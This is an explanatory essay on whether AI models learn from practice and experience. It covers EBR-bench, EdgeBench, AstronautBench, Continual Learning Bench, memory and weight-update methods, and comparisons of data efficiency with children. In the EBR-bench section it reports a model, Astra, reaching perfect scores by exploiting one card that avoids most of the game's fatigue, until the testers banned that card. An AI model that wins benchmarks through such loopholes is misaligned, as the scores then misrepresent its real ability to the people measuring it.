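Earthborne Rangers is a fairly obscure board game, played almost entirely with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, the first results from EBR-bench, a test based on the game. The models get the rulebook but have to discover how to play well. Each playthrough has 21 objectives and covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays 10 or 30 times and can take notes. Only the last fifth of its playthroughs count, so it is free to experiment before then.

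Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Their main weakness was managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck until it is empty and the day ends. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day.

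The models also tried few different decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. They had trouble following a good strategy as well as discovering one. When Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained just 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

A high final score wouldn't prove that practice helped. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5, for example, but it had started higher. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a learning score that deals with this:

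learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a long run − best of two playthroughs in a separate short run

In the short run, the model plays only twice and knows that both attempts count. If it completes 9 objectives in that run and 12 after eight practice playthroughs in the other, its learning score is the difference, 3. Subtracting largely cancels out the model's prior knowledge, which is the same in both runs, and the benefit of taking the better of two attempts.

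In July, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. Part of Opus 5.5's gain may be luck, because it is the best of several results and Epoch had by then cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five. Even so, several models now improve with practice.

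### People, a banned card and an audit

Epoch also recruited 15 people through its staff's personal and professional contacts, but two dropped out. The other 13 played on the same game engine for up to 60 hours. Epoch paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. They could play the game up to ten times, and their last two playthroughs counted. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

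People can't forget what they have learned and start again, so Epoch calculated their learning scores by subtracting their better score in the first two playthroughs from their better score in the last two. This could exaggerate their learning, because they knew the early games didn't count. Epoch found no sign in the records that anyone had deliberately played those games badly. The players were a small and unusual group, and some already knew the game, so their results don't show how a typical beginner would do.

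Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median participant on average. Astra first did so by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Epoch AI reported in October that this gave Astra a perfect score in more than half its attempts. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model spots "one weird trick". Several other leading models did about as well without the card as with it.

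The ban makes sense for a test of broad skill, but finding the trick was still a discovery, since earlier models had played the card without seeing its full potential. The perfect scores don't show how Astra found it. It may have learned the card's value by playing, or it may have read the card's text more carefully than other models had.

In July, Epoch paid an outside company, Generality Labs, to audit the test. The auditors admired it as a game benchmark but doubted that it measured learning well. A model could carry lessons forward only in its notes and in the summaries made by compaction, and the auditors thought the set-up limited both. They suggested switching off the notes and summaries to see how much they contributed. Epoch instead compared long runs with short ones, because a model's context fills up several times in each playthrough and the model could hardly finish without summaries.

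The auditors had also seen models leave contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. They proposed making the models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch refused because keeping useful notes and coping with compaction are part of the ability it wants to measure. The auditors also asked for many more playthroughs. Epoch tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they cost much more and added little. It also rejected using a single compaction method for all models, preferring to test each model as customers would use it.

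Epoch's own figures support the auditors' general point. When Epoch changed how full the context could get before compaction, GPT-5.5's score moved by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and Claude Fable 5's moved by 11.9 points in the opposite direction. A single software setting can therefore change a score as much as practice does for most models. Epoch accepts that its test probably doesn't measure the most a model could learn.

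### Experience or prior knowledge

Pretraining gives a model knowledge that helps it in almost any environment. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) warns that improvement due to this prior knowledge can look like learning. So can luck, because a model that makes enough random attempts will eventually do better than it did on its first.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, tried to separate experience from both. It has 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics. An AI agent works on each for 12 hours, and can submit its work for scoring as often as the task allows. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows

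S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. The curve alone doesn't show learning, since a best score can never fall.

ByteDance therefore tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, with the same 12 hours for each. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1. The model was the same, so prior knowledge can't explain the difference, and neither can the number of chances. But the continuous agent also kept its files, and a half-finished program is useful even if the agent learned nothing from writing it. The comparison also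 doesn't measure what the model learned within each two-hour attempt. The 6.9-point difference is therefore good evidence that keeping earlier work helps, but only a rough measure of learning.

To compare models, ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which their first attempts all scored around 7 points. Over the next two hours, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Across the leading models, the gain doubled roughly every three months. But similar first scores don't mean equal knowledge, and a model that knows more physics can make better use of the same error message.

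In one task, the agent probably used both feedback and prior knowledge. It had to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational waves detected. Over 12 hours, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. In one hour, after the feedback showed that its figures for the speed and separation of the two black holes were the weakest part, it raised that part's score from 64.2 to 89.0. It had no internet access, but it had probably read about this famous discovery in training, and that knowledge probably helped it find the correction.

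*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tests what a model learns by playing Outer Wilds, a video game about exploring a small solar system. After 22 minutes the sun explodes and everything resets except what the player knows. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played eight of these loops and kept a growing file of notes. After each loop it answered 164 questions about the game's world and had to cite the moments in its recorded play that supported each answer. Two AI judges checked the citations.

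Correct answers rose from 24 (14.6%) after the first loop to 44 (26.8%) after the eighth, but the judges found support for only 26 to 30 of those 44. The number of supported answers rose by only 8 or 11, depending on the judge, so only about half of the apparent gain clearly came from experience. The rest may have come from guesses, or from what GPT-6.1 Sol had read about the game, which came out in 2019. The judges may also have been too strict, since they could reject a recording that showed the right object without naming it. But a supported answer might also be something the model already knew and then happened to see.

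The model found no new entries for the game's log of rumours after the third loop, although it continued to reach new places. Of the 21 answers that became correct after that loop, 12 cited only earlier play, which suggests that the model was learning more from evidence it already had. Some of this improvement may just be inconsistency in its answers, because a net 11 answers that had been right became wrong over the same period.

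Yu and Tian ran each set-up only once, so these figures are rough. Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3, couldn't answer any questions about how to get somewhere or do something after eight loops of Outer Wilds. Outer Wilds has a three-dimensional world that changes whether or not the player acts, and the model had to steer through it with a gamepad or an unreliable control program. Yu and Tian can't yet tell whether it stopped making discoveries because it planned badly, couldn't carry out its plans or ran out of time.

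## Keeping what was learned, and what it costs compared with people

Everything GPT-6.1 Sol learned about Outer Wilds was in its file of notes. Its weights were the same after the eighth loop as before the first, so without the notes it would have had to explore the solar system again. An employee who learns from a mistake that claims above £75 need two signatures will still know it the following week, but a model that learns this in one session starts the next without it unless somebody has arranged a way to keep it.

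### Why the lessons disappear

Some products seem to remember their users, although using a model doesn't change its weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Claude stores information from earlier chats in a separate database and looks it up, much as it would open an attached file.

There is good reason not to adjust a model's weights after every user reaction. Hostile users could easily teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its original training.

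This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large models. A network uses the same weights for many facts, and training on expense rules moves those weights in whatever direction improves predictions about the rules. The penalty doesn't measure how those changes affect the model's French. The brain seems to avoid this problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap very little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

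Jessy Lin and colleagues measured severe forgetting in 2025. After they trained a model on new facts, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. With LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, the score still fell by 71%. The adapter can't have destroyed the old knowledge, because removing it restores the original model exactly, but the model couldn't retrieve much of that knowledge with the adapter attached. Lin and colleagues then used a network with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that a new fact activated much more than ordinary text did. The network learned the new facts equally well, and its score fell by only 11%.

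Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing older material into the new training data. This takes a lot of computation if the £75 threshold changes every year and each change means retraining the model on much of what it already knows.

### Keeping a record

The simplest way for a model to keep what it learned in context is never to end the session. People often say that new employees aren't worth their pay for the first six months, and Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts this remedy, raises the possibility of fitting those six months into the context window. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 125 eight-hour working days, that is 2 million words, or perhaps 2.7 million tokens, which would nearly fit, since several models already accept between one and two million. But screens and diagrams would take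 up a lot more room, and models tend to use a long context less well than a short one.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a record of past work helps. It has six tasks, each a long series of related problems. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon reviews. The labels are obscure, and electronics prices are in whole cents while all other prices are in dollars. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. If it learns on question 2 that electronics prices are in cents, it shouldn't need to find that out again on question 12. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables and reformats some columns, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

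A strong model could score well on this without learning anything, so every system also goes through the problems with its memory wiped before each one. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists the current ranking of 12 systems, eight of which are shown in the table. "Reward" is where a system's score falls between GPT-5.4's score without memory and the best possible score.

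| What the system keeps | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| The full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| One long conversation, summarised when it gets too long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| The full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Extracted memories, with the ten most relevant retrieved (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
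| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| A playbook of lessons, updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using software designed to manage memory. This holds for reward, but less clearly for gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 produced a larger gain than keeping the full history, and in the original paper the two gains were about equal, with wide margins of error. Mem0 still ended up with the lower reward because it apparently did worse than plain GPT-5.4 before it had any memories to use.

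Notes had one advantage, which appeared when a task changed partway through. Sonnet with its own notes carried over more of what it had learned than any other system, while GPT-5.4 with the full history carried over almost nothing and gained only by adapting again after each change. In the database task, systems commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In a task about estimating patients' survival from a series of medical studies, no system learned the hidden structure at all.

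It is hard to tell whether a gain of 24% is poor without knowing what people would achieve, and Snorkel AI is still working on human results for some of the tasks. The ranking also includes no model newer than April 2026. By October, newer models had started to improve with practice at Epoch's board game, so the current leaders would probably do better on these tasks too.

### Lessons that agents ignore

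Condensing experience into lessons should save space without losing much. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with such lessons to check whether agents use them. They tested four existing designs for agents that store experience, using models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the designs keep both full records of past successes and short lessons from past attempts, while the fourth keeps only lessons.

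Blanking out the full records, or swapping in records of unrelated tasks, made the agents perform much worse. Garbling the lessons, or replacing them with unrelated advice or strings of symbols such as "%$#&", made hardly any difference. Larger models solved more tasks, but changing the lessons affected them just as little. The contrast between records and lessons was weaker on tests of factual knowledge, probably because the models could often answer from what they had learned in pretraining.

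Ignoring a garbled lesson is sensible, so that result alone would prove little. But an agent that relied on a good lesson should do worse without it, and the agents mostly didn't. In the design that stored only lessons, removing them did lower the scores, but filling the same space with meaningless symbols had little effect. The block of text seems to have helped for some reason unrelated to its content.

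Zhao and colleagues think one cause is that many of the lessons were too vague to act on. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, gave exact positions and numbered changes, and Astra clearly used them. An employer who lets a model keep notes should therefore look for entries like "£80 hotel returned, second signature missing" and distrust ones like "always check the policy carefully".

An agent can also get worse at tasks when neither its weights nor its notes have changed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents more and more tools, written skills and helper agents, then retests them on tasks they could do before. The agents often did worse simply because they had more options. The largest loss was 34.7%, in a case involving helper agents.

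### Changing the weights during use

The other approach is to let a model learn from its work the way it learned in training. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and SEAL fine-tunes the model on those notes. SEAL then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of notes that led to better answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights got 33.5% of the questions right after training on the passages themselves, and 47.0% after training on notes it had learned to write this way. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, worked about as well. But when Zweiger and colleagues made many updates in a row, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

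Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for a single problem. For an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with three worked examples, the software can hide one example's answer, use the other two as the demonstration, and make more practice puzzles by rotating and reflecting the grids. It briefly trains an adapter on these puzzles and then tries the real question. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used this method to get a model with 8 billion weights to 53% on the public puzzles, and in some comparisons it multiplied accuracy by six. Their software discarded the adapter after each puzzle, so the model didn't keep what it had learned.

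Several newer designs add room for new knowledge. Google's Titans runs a small memory network beside a frozen main model and updates the small network when the input is surprising. In a later Google proposal, described in DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, the model periodically "sleeps". It stops taking input, moves the contents of its short-term memory into newly added weights, and then practises on text it has generated. Adding weights avoids overwriting the old ones, but the model keeps growing.

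Researchers at Georgia Tech tested updating language models with news from an invented future, Inc. Russia reports. Their 41 scenarios run from 2030 to 2035 and include a World Cup that Brazil wins and a typhoon that hits Japan, so no model can have read about them. Their method, Synapse, has another model write news articles and questions about the events, along with examples of good and bad answers, and fine-tunes the target model on these. Gemma 3 then answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% using one of the better existing methods. It learned exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, less well, and searching a database still worked better for those.

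In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere let a model edit its own weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the 27-billion-weight model had some graded answers to maths problems and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. In the best of eight reported sessions, its edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight, it withdrew its edit, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Lasting learning would require improvements to accumulate, but every session started from the original weights.

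### How much is missing

In June 2025, Patel popularized the subject of continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing existing ones. He called its absence a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution for several years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that autumn. But Amodei had said in August that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer, which reports all this, also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks the problem mostly distracts researchers. He expects larger systems to reach something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method.

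Patel replies to the argument from long contexts that a growing record is a poor substitute for learning. The stored computation for a context grows with everything the model takes in, whereas people compress what they learn, and the compression helps them generalise. He also finds the present arrangement wasteful, because almost none of the model's experience from serving users changes its weights. Serving users takes, by his estimate, 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computing power, and it is where the model is used in real organisations and makes real mistakes.

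With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction doesn't seem to have come true if it means weights that keep learning in daily use. The methods above either work on small models, lose earlier learning, or start afresh each time. If he meant systems that get better at a job the longer they do it, he was closer, since several models now do that using only a context and some notes. Notes work well for an expense rule, because somebody can write it down, but it is less clear how they could hold what a good editor knows about pacing.

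Patel still sees the gap but has become more optimistic about the outcome. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030, because progress in AI research is easy to measure and models may therefore find better learning methods themselves.

### Intelligence as efficiency

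In 2019 François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer with enough practice data or built-in knowledge can give a system almost any level of skill at one task, and the system may still be unable to do the next. For each task, his definition roughly divides the difficulty of generalising from what the system had already met by the sum of its priors (the relevant knowledge it started with) and its experience (the practice it then needed). If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent in this sense, unless the first person had already spent years on a very similar game.

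The number of examples a model needs matters for the claim that it can learn anything, because it needs examples for each new concept, and for many concepts few are available. Someone who only wants a model to play chess well can ignore this.

### A child's words and a model's

A child who takes in 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day will have taken in about 210 million by the age of 18. The Dwarkesh Podcast rounds this to 200 million tokens and puts the training data of a leading model at tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the child's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel's "close to a million fold" is therefore at the top of the range, but the gap is very large even at the low end.

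One argument for a smaller gap between models and people is that evolution did the child's pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes at most, while a large model's weights take up terabytes, so evolution can't have handed down anything like a trained network, though it may have handed down a good way of learning. That is right, but a useful prior can be small. The rule that objects persist when nobody is looking would take up very little space and greatly reduce the evidence an infant needs. A better answer is that models still learn inefficiently after pretraining, which is supposed to make up for what evolution gave the child. Companies still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single professional skill, and a model may make hundreds of attempts at each practice problem where a student makes one or two.

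If we also count what children see, hear and touch, Patel estimates that a childhood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has only a hundred times as much data. But people who have been blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so it seems unlikely that intelligence depends mostly on the sensory data they missed.

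Perhaps models are simply too small, since the brain has about 100 trillion connections and larger networks learn more from each token. A standard scaling law lets us check. It gives the average penalty on new text as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is a floor that no model can get below, and the published fit has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When developers divide their computation between size and data in the best way, the middle term is β/α, or 0.82, times the last one. An infinitely large network would make the middle term vanish. The last term could then be 1.82 times as big for the same loss, which allows D to shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Unlimited size would therefore save less than a factor of ten, out of a gap of tens of thousands. The law describes one family of networks trained in one way, so it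 doesn't rule out a better method of learning. It does make it very unlikely that size alone will close the gap.

### What a model learns from a child's share

Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has asked researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, about what a child has encountered by early adolescence on a more cautious count than Patel's. A smaller division allows 10 million. In the first year, the best model told grammatical from ungrammatical sentences about as well as Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and scored higher overall.

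Most of English grammar can evidently be learned from about as many words as a child encounters. But models trained on so little text lack the broader knowledge needed to fix a Python project or explain the causes of a war. The winning design also went through its text hundreds of times, which no child does, so it used a lot of computation despite the small amount of text. Many teams tried presenting easy material first, as parents do, but this mostly didn't help.

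This suggests that a good part of the 50,000-fold gap comes from breadth. A leading model is trained on text about every subject in many languages, which a child doesn't need in order to learn what children know. The gap for a single subject is smaller, but nobody has measured it well.

### Why loss began to fall faster

In November 2026 there was some evidence that pretraining had improved sharply. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's models predict a sample of its own code that they hadn't trained on. The average penalty per token was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

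The evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the penalty fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. One would normally expect the decline to slow, because under the usual scaling laws each further reduction takes a larger increase in data and computation.

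The figures don't establish that models now get more out of each example, because OpenAI didn't say how much text or computation went into each model. The company attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only to a smaller extent to AI's own contributions. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect together. This more mundane explanation fits the timing well.

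Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later speed-up look steeper than it was, though it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 itself. Anthropic has since published its own curve in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also shows loss falling over time.

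Even if models do learn more per token, the gain might come from better training text rather than a better ability to learn. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The main improvements in the data were better filtering and synthetic text.

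### Efficiency within a session

After training, models compare much better with people. Astra finished nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person, and GPT-4.1 gained about as much from a Kanuri dictionary as a linguist did. Learning scores on EBR-bench are less favorable to models, but these results don't suggest that models are tens of thousands of times less efficient than people, as they are during training.

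Mowshowitz finds similar evidence in OpenAI's figures. GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly any better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, yet it was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from the later stages of training and from reasoning before the answer, which text-prediction loss doesn't measure. A model can therefore get much better at working from a few examples in its prompt while still needing the same amount of training data.

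Chollet's definition complicates the comparison because it takes priors into account. Astra brought to each game everything it had learned from trillions of tokens, and perhaps from training on similar games. The people brought two or more decades of life. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to even this out by requiring very little knowledge, but it can't remove the advantage of general habits of experiment and planning, which one side may have practised far more. Astra's small number of actions shows that it learns quickly now, but not that it needed little training to become such a learner.

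A model's pretraining is finished before anyone uses it, and all its users share the benefit. If a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has a billion users, that is 100,000 tokens per user, or about 75,000 words, which a child hears in less than three days. By that measure, even extremely inefficient training is acceptable for concepts that many people want a model to know, like English or Python. But the £75 rule serves only one office, and nobody can supply thousands of examples of every local habit. For such concepts, how efficiently the model learns within a session and whether it retains the result afterwards matter much more than how much data pretraining required.
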